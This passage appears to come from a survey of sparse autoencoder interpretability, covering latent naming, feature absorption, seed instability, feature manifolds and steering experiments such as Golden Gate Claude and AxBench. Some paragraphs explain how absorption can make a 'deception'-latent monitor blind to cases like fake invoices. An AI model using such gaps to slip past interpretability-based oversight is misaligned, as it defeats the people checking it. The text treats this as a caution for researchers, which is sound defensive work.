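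A random network can do well because it preserves much of the structure of its input. A token always enters as the same vector, and the random layers don't erase its identity. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for a single token without the network having learned anything about the token's meaning. In one fully randomized network, a latent responded to "Stark" in the place name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. Such a latent is easy to describe, although Llama described this one as being about people or entities with authority.

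To distinguish these latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activity equally among eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Some latents in the trained models had both high entropy and good names, which suggests that they responded to a shared meaning instead of a single word.

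The result is therefore a problem for the average score as a measure of success, but it doesn't prove that latents in trained models are meaningless. When Paulo and colleagues instead randomized the SAE and kept the trained model, the median fuzzing score fell to 0.55. An SAE has to be trained to find nameable latents, but it can sometimes find them in an untrained model.

### Fifty million names, mostly without published tests

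The largest public collection is Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up a latent, read its name and see the text that activates it. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) counted more than 60 million latents, features and concepts from 11 models, and more than 50 million explanations. By October 2026 the site listed about 40 models and let users search over 50 million latents and other directions. These totals cover many dictionaries, so they count similar latents many times.

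Naming features costs much less than testing the names. Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that their pipeline could name a million latents for $200. At that rate, 50 million names would cost about $10,000. Testing them all would cost about $294,000 using detection with Llama, and about $110 million using the most expensive version of simulation, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer.

Neuronpedia's home page and Lin's announcement give no count of tested names. Published studies usually test a few hundred. Paulo and colleagues, for example, compared naming methods on just over 500 latents and scoring methods on 800.

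In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected by hand 200 random latents that Neuronpedia lists for layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, with discouraging results. The latents came from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of about 262,000.

| What they found | Latents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent pattern in the strongest examples | 155 | 77.5% |
| Coherent pattern, accurate name | 23 | 11.5% |
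| Coherent pattern, inaccurate name | 22 | 11% |

This is a small sample from one dictionary, but an automatic filter gave a similar result. Meng and colleagues had a language model judge whether each latent's examples were coherent and its name specific and accurate. After setting aside 2,200 names from the layer 31 dictionary for testing, they had enough good ones left for a training set of 12,000 but not 24,000, which implies that roughly 5% to 10% of the latents passed. In the layer 16 dictionary, at least 19% passed. Good names were also more common among low-numbered latents, which contribute more to the reconstruction because of how Gemma Scope 2 was trained.

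### Unexamined, or hard to name?

A latent can lack a name because the text used to examine it rarely or never activates it. When Paulo and colleagues ran a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 over 10 million tokens, about 15% of the latents in a typical layer were never active, so there were no examples to show the language model that names them. Another 15% or so were active no more than 200 times. When they used passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256, the share that was never active dropped to 5%. With text closer to the SAE's training data, it was 1%.

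The 155 latents in Meng and colleagues' check differ because people looked at their strongest examples and still found no pattern. Some may combine unrelated things, and others may have a clear effect on the model's output or depend on more text than a short passage shows. OpenAI also suggests that a neuron may represent a concept people have no word for. Failing to find a name by one method doesn't show which explanation is right.

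Counts of names can't distinguish latents that can't be named from latents that nobody has tried to name. Neuronpedia's 2025 totals include about 10 million more entries than explanations, but they don't show how many of the unexplained entries anyone had tried to name. Having a name doesn't show that a latent is nameable either, because a language model can write a name for a set of unrelated passages.

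### Do newer methods write better names?

In 2023, people could still write better explanations than GPT-4. Neuronpedia began partly as a game in which players described neurons, and half of their more than 10,000 explanations outscored GPT-4's. Paulo and colleagues later found that explanations by Llama 3.1 70B scored about as well as those by people, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, didn't do much better. This suggests that the writer's ability is no longer the main limit on their quality, at least when the writer sees only a list of short passages.

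Some newer methods test a name on counterexamples and then revise it. Transluce, a research organization, fine-tuned a small model on high-scoring neuron descriptions. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe a whole activation in words instead of naming one latent.

SAEVerbalizer names a latent from its decoder direction, without showing the writer any text that activates it. Meng and colleagues give a language model a fixed prompt that ends "The target concept is:" and change its activations at the last four tokens:

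h′ = h + 0.2 n v̂

Here v̂ is the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, and n is the average length of the activations at those tokens. They fine-tune the model's later layers to complete the sentence with the latent's name, using Neuronpedia names that passed their filter. The fine-tuned model can then name new latents without another search through millions of tokens.

They measured how often the new names agreed with filtered Neuronpedia names for latents outside the training set. For layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the agreement was:

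| Latents used for training | Names that passed the filter | Names that passed a stricter filter | Stricter filter, low-numbered latents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

The jump from under 3% shows that a model can learn to turn a direction into words. But a new name can agree with the existing one and still be inaccurate. The test was also lenient, because it counted two names as agreeing if one was a broader version of the other, so "names of drugs" would probably have matched "drug dosages". Meng and colleagues don't report scores on the usual tests, detection and fuzzing, so we can't tell from their results whether the new names would score higher than the old ones.

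In a few cases the new name does look better. For one latent whose strongest token is always "forever", Neuronpedia's name is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and SAEVerbalizer's is "forever". Performance was worse deeper in the model. At layer 53, agreement was about 25% on the whole-dictionary tests, even with 24,000 training examples. All the test latents already had a name that had passed the filter, so the results don't show whether the method could name any of the 155 latents in which people found no pattern.

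## Are the latents the model's own units?

Claiming to have found some share of a model's features makes sense only if the model has a fixed set of features to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* lists three properties such a set would need: it would be unique (different searches would find the same features), complete, and atomic (no feature would break down into simpler ones). SAE dictionaries have fallen short on all three, and some of the problems get worse as dictionaries grow.

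### Splitting and combining

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, they found three: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". Splitting like this can be harmless, because anyone who finds both latents can still tell which tokens start with the letter.

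Larger SAEs add some new information and repeat some that smaller ones already have. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* separates these effects by "stitching", which copies latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent lowers the smaller SAE's error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already had that information and now adds it twice. The researchers used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smallest SAE was incomplete. Most of the other 879 represented much the same information as the smallest SAE's 768 latents.

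Some latents in large dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones, because the sparsity penalty can favour one "Korean citation" latent over separate latents for Korean and for citations. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, the penalty can favour nine latents, one for each combination, over six, one for each colour and each shape.

To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent SAE. The second SAE had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-latents explained only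 55% of the variance in the directions, so they don't fully account for the original latents.

### Why a "starts with S" latent misses the word "short"

Absorption is a more troublesome kind of splitting. In one SAE for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, latent 6,510 seems to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which counts both missed words and false alarms, is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't activate on "short", a word the model can spell. Latent 1,085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

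To check whether this second latent also carries the information about the first letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent points only slightly along this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the main latent is on other S-words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After they removed the S component from the latent's direction, switching it off had little effect, which indicates that the specific latent had absorbed the general feature.

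Training favors this because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions s and t, each of length 1. The activation on "short" is then s + t. With one latent for each direction, both are active and the penalty is 2. If the "short" latent points along s + t instead, it can rebuild the activation by itself. Since s + t has length √2, the penalty is then about 1.41.

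The "starts with S" latent now has to be inactive on "short", or it would add s a second time. It can do this if its encoder compares activations with s − t:

on "short": (s − t) · (s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0

on other S-words: (s − t) · s = 1

The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the version with a gap uses fewer active latents, so its loss is lower. Absorption also helps a TopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty, because it frees one of the K active latents for something else.

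Chanin and colleagues produced the same pattern with four artificial features, all perpendicular to each other, so the pattern doesn't require superposition. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents learned each one perfectly. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

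"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more latents and in SAEs with fewer latents active per token. The paper's count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes its place.

Absorption creates blind spots in a monitor that are hard to notice. Suppose a company raises an alarm whenever a "deception" latent is active, and the dictionary also has a latent for fake invoices. If the fake-invoice latent has absorbed deception, the monitor misses fake invoices every time. Lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't help, because the deception latent's activation is exactly zero on them. Reading the texts that activate the deception latent wouldn't help either, since they would all be real examples of deception.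 The company would have to collect examples of deception without using the latent, then check which ones it misses.

### Two training runs, two dictionaries

SAE training starts from random numbers, which a computer generates from a number called the seed. If SAEs found a unique set of features, changing the seed should make little difference.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired each of the 32,768 latents in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity between partners. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of latents met this threshold.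 For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a Pythia dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Latents that recurred in more SAEs tended to have better names, but some unmatched latents also had good ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its name scored 0.87 on detection. The latent paired with it in the other SAE was almost unrelated.

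The design of the SAE accounts for some of the difference. The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or let more of them be active, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, reported that over 90% of latents were shared.

A larger experiment makes the instability look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% and 30%, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and this study compared only decoder directions. Most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the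 first group was larger.

Removing some of the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable ones) and often responded to superficial patterns in spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations but only 11% of those for stable latents. These are again averages, though, which can hide a rare but dangerous behaviour.

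Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from different runs lie in much the same region of activation space, and that this region has fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable latents span. For example, one run might place three latents in a plane at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, while another places them at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can rebuild every point in the plane. But each latent is 60° from its nearest counterparts, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the runs share no latents by the 0.7 rule. Both runs recover the same plane, but each set of latents is only one of many ways to divide it.

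### When could an SAE find the true features?

Researchers must choose how many latents can be active on each token. They usually treat this as a trade-off, in which fewer active latents are easier to read but leave a larger error. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that choosing the wrong number also produces the wrong latents.

Suppose two perpendicular features, a and b, often occur together, and the SAE may use only one latent per token. If its latents point exactly along a and b, the SAE reconstructs either feature perfectly when that feature occurs alone. When both are present, it misses one, giving a squared error of 1. Tilting each latent 10° towards the other raises the error to 0.03 when a feature occurs alone, but lowers it to 0.66 when both are present. If the three cases are equally common, the average error drops from 0.33 to 0.24. Training will therefore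 tilt the latents, so each one will represent a mixture of a and b.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations with 50 known features, 11 of them present on average. An SAE with an average of 11 active latents learned all 50 correctly. With only 5 active, every latent mixed features together, but the SAE's squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE built from the correct features with 5 active. Choosing between the two by reconstruction error would therefore have meant rejecting the one with the correct features. With 18 active latents, the trained SAE learned many features correctly but mixed others.

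Features that occur together less often than chance would predict also get mixed, but with opposite signs. For example, a latent for French poetry could acquire a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature.

Nobody knows the right number of active latents per token for a real model. On more than 100 classification tasks, SAEs for small Gemma and Llama models did best with about 200, while public SAEs often have fewer than 100. But Chanin and colleagues had found the cleanest first-letter latents for the same Gemma model in SAEs with roughly 25 to 100. There may be no single right number, since in one SAE with 750 active latents, some latents seemed purer than at 200 and others more mixed.

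*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies mathematically one case in which an SAE recovers every feature. The analysis covers a simplified SAE that has no biases and uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder. It assumes that features occur independently of one another and overlap in simple patterns, such as opposite pairs or triangles. If the features are so sparse that two are almost never present at once, the best possible SAE recovers them exactly. This solution is unique if the SAE also has exactly as many latents as there are features.

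Otherwise, the latents can point in the right directions and still give the wrong strengths. In one of their examples, three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two dimensions. The second and third point in opposite directions, so they mostly cancel, leaving an activation of (0.5, 0.2). The SAE gives the features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the second feature look weaker than the first when it is actually the strongest.

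This example may be weaker evidence about SAEs than it seems. Features with true strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation, so no method could distinguish the two cases using that activation alone, and neither could a later layer of the model that read only that activation. If the model's "own" features are the ones its later layers can use, the SAE's answer might be right.

As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions where more features overlap. This made the latents easier to interpret in their experiments. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the theory's simplified assumptions limit how far it applies to language models. Independence is an especially strong assumption, because a word and its first letter always occur together.

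### Features shaped like circles

The features described so far are each a single direction, but some concepts seem to need more than one. In a second 2024 paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels and colleagues found days of the week arranged in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) and other studies found open-ended numerical quantities arranged in order along a line. Researchers call such shapes feature manifolds.

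In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar shapes for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. To test whether these shapes affect the model's output, they moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for a neighbouring one, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The output probabilities changed smoothly too. They concede that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because real activations may not fit the strict mathematical definition.

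An SAE can represent a circle in two ways. It can use a small, fixed group of latents that spans the whole plane, with a point's position given by their relative strengths. Or it can tile the circle, with each latent responding to one stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two, with many redundant latents responding to overlapping stretches. Someone looking at only one of these latents could easily miss the circle. The mixture could also explain some of the differences between seeds, since there are many equally good ways to tile a circle.

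Tiling could also use up the dictionary's latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, start with features that are either off or on at a fixed strength. Each needs only one latent, so the best SAE with N latents learns the N most common features. For a feature whose values lie on a circle, however, they found that adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly, up to dozens of latents, as each covered a shorter arc. If such a feature is common enough, covering it more finely can reduce the loss more than learning a rare new concept would.

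Their model has two quantities. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), so a larger α means that features become rare more quickly. The loss on a shape with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β, so a small β means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. If every feature is a shape of this kind and β is smaller than α, then

number of features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

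With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, the exponent is 0.8, and ten times as many latents find only about 6.3 times as many features. Even in a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents went to that manifold.

In Claude 3 Sonnet, ten times as many live latents reached concepts about ten times as rare, but this frequency cutoff alone can't show whether the new latents went to new concepts or mostly to tiling. The mathematical model predicts the pattern if there is no tiling and concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, for which α is 0. It predicts almost the same pattern if α is larger, β is close to 0 and most of the latents are tiling.

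Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste latents in this way, because nobody knows α or β for a real model. But in their experiments, SAEs didn't tile an artificial shape when its points also varied in distance from the centre, and extra latents soon stopped helping. If real features vary in strength like this, tiling may use up few latents.

### Changing the design or changing the claim

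Some researchers argue that neurons are better units. Others keep SAEs but train them differently. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the best-known redesign, the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The first group of latents must reconstruct the activation alone, the first two groups must reconstruct it together, and so on up to the full dictionary.

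This weakens the training pressure toward absorption. In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent is active on "short", the small dictionary misses only t, for a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the error is 2, so training now favors keeping it active. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) credits the design with reducing absorption, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that it is also among the best designs for classifying text and removing chosen concepts. But the second paper points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that different training runs will find the same latents.

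Gerasimov and colleagues addressed that problem by pooling latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates and building a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But the training also moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

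Another option is to treat groups of latents as the units. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by whether they tended to be active together or separately. On artificial data, this recovered the original shapes without labels. In Llama, it found known shapes and some new ones. They consider it the best current option but unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

The more modest reply is that latents can be useful even if they aren't the model's own units. Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a list of the features the model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* likewise advises researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

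Lamsiyah and colleagues make this position more precise by separating four questions that studies often run together:

- Recoverability: does the method find the true features, where somebody knows what they are?
- Interpretability: does a latent's name correctly predict when it is active or what it does?
- Faithfulness: does the explanation describe computations that the model actually uses?
- Utility: does the latent help with a particular task?

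Interpretability, recoverability and utility don't guarantee one another. For instance, SAEs trained on random networks can have latents with good names, so interpretability doesn't establish recoverability. Utility also depends on the goal. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one system that removes information about language to improve multilingual search, and another that strengthens it to make a model answer in a chosen language. Both can work whether or not "language" is one of the model's basic units.

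The lack of a unique dictionary matters more for showing that something is absent than for showing that it is present. If researchers find a latent for flattery and confirm what it does, the result stands even if another run would have divided flattery differently. They learn much less from failing to find a latent for deception, because another dictionary might contain one. In Pythia-160M, about a third of one dictionary's latents had no match in eight others, so searching any one of those eight would have missed them.

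## What does steering one feature show?

In May 2024, Anthropic put a modified version of Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In Willison's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), its first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate".

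Anthropic increased the activation of a single latent, number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, but didn't state in its announcement by how much. In the paper published the same week, Templeton and colleagues clamped this latent to 10 times its maximum activation, and the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

This shows that pushing the activations far enough along one direction changes some of the model's outputs. Templeton and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, calling their steering experiments "compelling evidence" that their interpretations of latents match how the model uses them.

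Their argument for this was good because they named the latents from text on which the latents were active, then clamped them on text where they were inactive, so each test could have shown the name to be wrong. One latent from the smallest dictionary is active on many kinds of error in computer code, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When they clamped it to 3 times its maximum on correct code, the model output a made-up error message. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on code with a bug, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. Another latent is active on functions that add numbers. When they clamped it to 5 times its maximum, the model output 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and described the function as returning a sum.

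These results are harder to dismiss than the bridge result because the changes are specific and, for the error latent, go in both directions. But they cover only a few latents out of millions, and Templeton and colleagues chose several of their main examples because they were straightforward to interpret.

The experiments also explain little about the rest of the model. When Golden Gate Claude recommended paying a toll, it had to interpret the question, retrieve the fact that the bridge charges a toll, and write a grammatical answer. Clamping the feature changed the topic, but parts of the model that nobody had explained did everything else.

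### Does the model normally use the direction this way?

A direction steered to 10 times its normal maximum can have effects that it never has at ordinary strengths. It can also change the output in the expected way without playing any part in the model's normal computation. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a tiny network to show how this can happen.

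The network takes in a number x and returns the same number. It has three hidden units, with values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ carries x to the output. The value of h₁ also changes with x but has no effect on the output, while h₂ is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

Makelov and colleagues studied activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one input and copies in part of its activation from another. Suppose the input is 3 and the copied values come from a run on 5:

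| What is copied from the run on 5 | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| h₃ | (3, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |
| h₂ | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The component along (1, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 3) | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ along (1, 1, 0) only because of h₁. Copying that difference changes h₁ and h₂ by equal amounts, which activates h₂ and produces the same output as copying h₃. A researcher who tried only this direction could conclude that the network stores x there.

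Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The task resembled the earlier one about Bilbo and Frodo. One of two named people gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. They searched one MLP layer for the direction that most effectively changed which name the model preferred. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although patching the whole layer didn't reduce it at all. They then removed the part of the direction that can't affect any later layer. If the remaining part had carried the signal by itself, the patch would have worked as well as before, but its effect dropped to 13.5%.

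They ran the same search on the residual stream and found a direction that reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it. Removing the part with no effect on later layers lowered the reduction only to 127.5%. They argue that the residual stream, which is where the Golden Gate latent comes from, is less prone to the illusion. SAEs also learn directions by reconstructing activations, not by searching for ones that change the output. The result therefore shows that a successful intervention can't by itself rule out an illusion, but it doesn't show that the Golden Gate latent is one.

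Researchers dispute how serious the problem is. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the technical definition, and that the cases in real models come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the tiny network are somewhat artificial. Rotating the axes of its hidden layer could make the "illusory" direction the one that determines the output.

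Switching a latent off where it is naturally active tests its normal use better than clamping it to an extreme value elsewhere. Liu and Deng did this with latents that promote a clear cluster of words. On the text that activated each latent most strongly, removing it changed the score of the latent's top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a latent of similar strength with no clear cluster changed the score by only 0.02 to 0.13. So some latents do affect the words they seem to promote at strengths that occur naturally.

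### Could another direction do the same job?

Changing one part of a model may change a behaviour even if the behaviour is not located there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, can reproduce.

They first located each fact with a method called causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers at a time. If the probability recovered, those layers seemed to carry the fact.

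Next, they used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would give a false answer. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work best at the layers that tracing identifies.

Edits did not work better where tracing results were stronger. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, tracing results and editing success had a correlation of −0.13, and in most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so the same false answer could be written into many different layers.

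Hase and colleagues then changed the editing problem to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. In that version, the tracing results did predict editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes. An edit could therefore work by activating a normally unused pathway, whether or not the fact is stored in the edited layer.

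Clamping a latent is a different intervention from editing weights, but the same caution applies. Golden Gate Claude doesn't show that latent 31,164,353 is the only or best direction for making Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. Researchers can also steer with single neurons, and in a large 2025 comparison, simpler ways of finding a direction often worked better than an SAE.

### Effects that the name leaves out

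Even the Golden Gate latent's name doesn't fully describe it. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, but it also activates weakly on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. Steering can reveal larger mismatches between a latent's name and its effects.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports tests of 29 latents from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, all related to social bias or political views. The researchers steered with each one at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured the model's general knowledge and bias. For all 29, accuracy on the knowledge tests stayed fairly steady between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply beyond that, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. If these strengths are multiples of a latent's maximum activation, as in the earlier experiments, the Golden Gate clamp of 10 was well outside the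 steady range.

Inside the usable range, steering had clear effects, but not always the expected ones. These are the changes as the strength rose from −5 to 5:

| Latent | Effect suggested by its name | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Gender bias awareness" | Gender bias score rose by 10% | Age bias score rose by 13% |
| "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" | Anti-abortion answers rose by 50% | Anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6% |

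The anti-abortion latent didn't appear to be active on text about immigration, yet it changed the answers about immigration far more than a latent specifically about immigration did (3.9%). The name "Gender bias awareness" in the first row shows another weakness of names. It describes the text that activates the latent, but a reader could reasonably have expected turning the latent up to reduce bias.

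Two latents gave more useful results. Turning up "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple perspectives and balance" tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of one benchmark. At a strength of 5, the second latent lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on that benchmark.

The test covered only 29 latents and relied on multiple-choice questions, with just 10 sampled answers to each. Anthropic steered on the user's question as well as the model's answer, which may have changed how the model understood the question. Some of the side effects may not be specific to steering, since limited experiments found that prompts had comparable on-target and off-target effects.

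Steering also had side effects in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering a feature related to refusal made the model refuse more safe requests and lowered its scores on factual and reasoning benchmarks. The model never refused a benchmark question, so extra refusals don't explain the lower scores.

### AxBench: steering against prompts and simple baselines

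A few striking examples can't show whether SAE steering works better than the alternatives. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen ways to steer a model towards a concept. They tested two layers in each of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's names for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to match it.

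In concept detection, one of AxBench's two tasks, each method scores how strongly a passage expresses a concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote 144 training examples per concept and about 72 more for testing, including near misses that used a related word in a different sense. The result is an AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

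In the steering task, the model answers 10 ordinary instructions per concept while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three is 0, the score is 0. Fluent text that ignores the concept therefore scores 0, as does a string of repeated "bridge" tokens. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, used half of the instructions to choose the best one for each concept, and scored it on the other half.

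| Method | How it steers | Detection | Steering | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | Learns a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | Retrains all the weights | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
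| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | Uses the latent with the matching name | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE, chosen with labels | Uses the latent that best detects the concept in the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
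| LAT | Uses the main direction of difference between random pairs of activations | 0.712 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| PCA | Uses the direction of greatest variation in examples of the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | Uses the probe's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | Learns a direction that makes the example responses more likely | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

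Prompting was the best way to steer, and its lead grew with model size. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it scored about 1.07 at both layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs. Difference in means, which needs only two averages and a subtraction, also beat SAEs. On detection, SAEs did worse than a simple classifier that counts words (0.914) but beat two methods based on gradients (0.426 and 0.246).

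A direction that reliably detects a concept can still be a poor way to steer the model toward it. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst ways to steer. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to SAEs. Most of the other methods learned from labelled examples of each concept, while an ordinary SAE needs none. Some of Neuronpedia's names for the latents were probably wrong or shallow, so AxBench partly measures the quality of those names. But the benchmark included only concepts that were supposed to have a latent, so it didn't test the gaps in coverage that an arbitrary list of concepts would expose.

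The success of prompting also shows that controlling a model doesn't require understanding it. A prompt can make a model talk about a bridge, but that isn't evidence that the person who wrote it knows how the model works. Unlike prompting, steering a latent identifies a direction inside the model that affects its output, but better control wouldn't make this a fuller explanation of the model.

### Choosing latents by what they do

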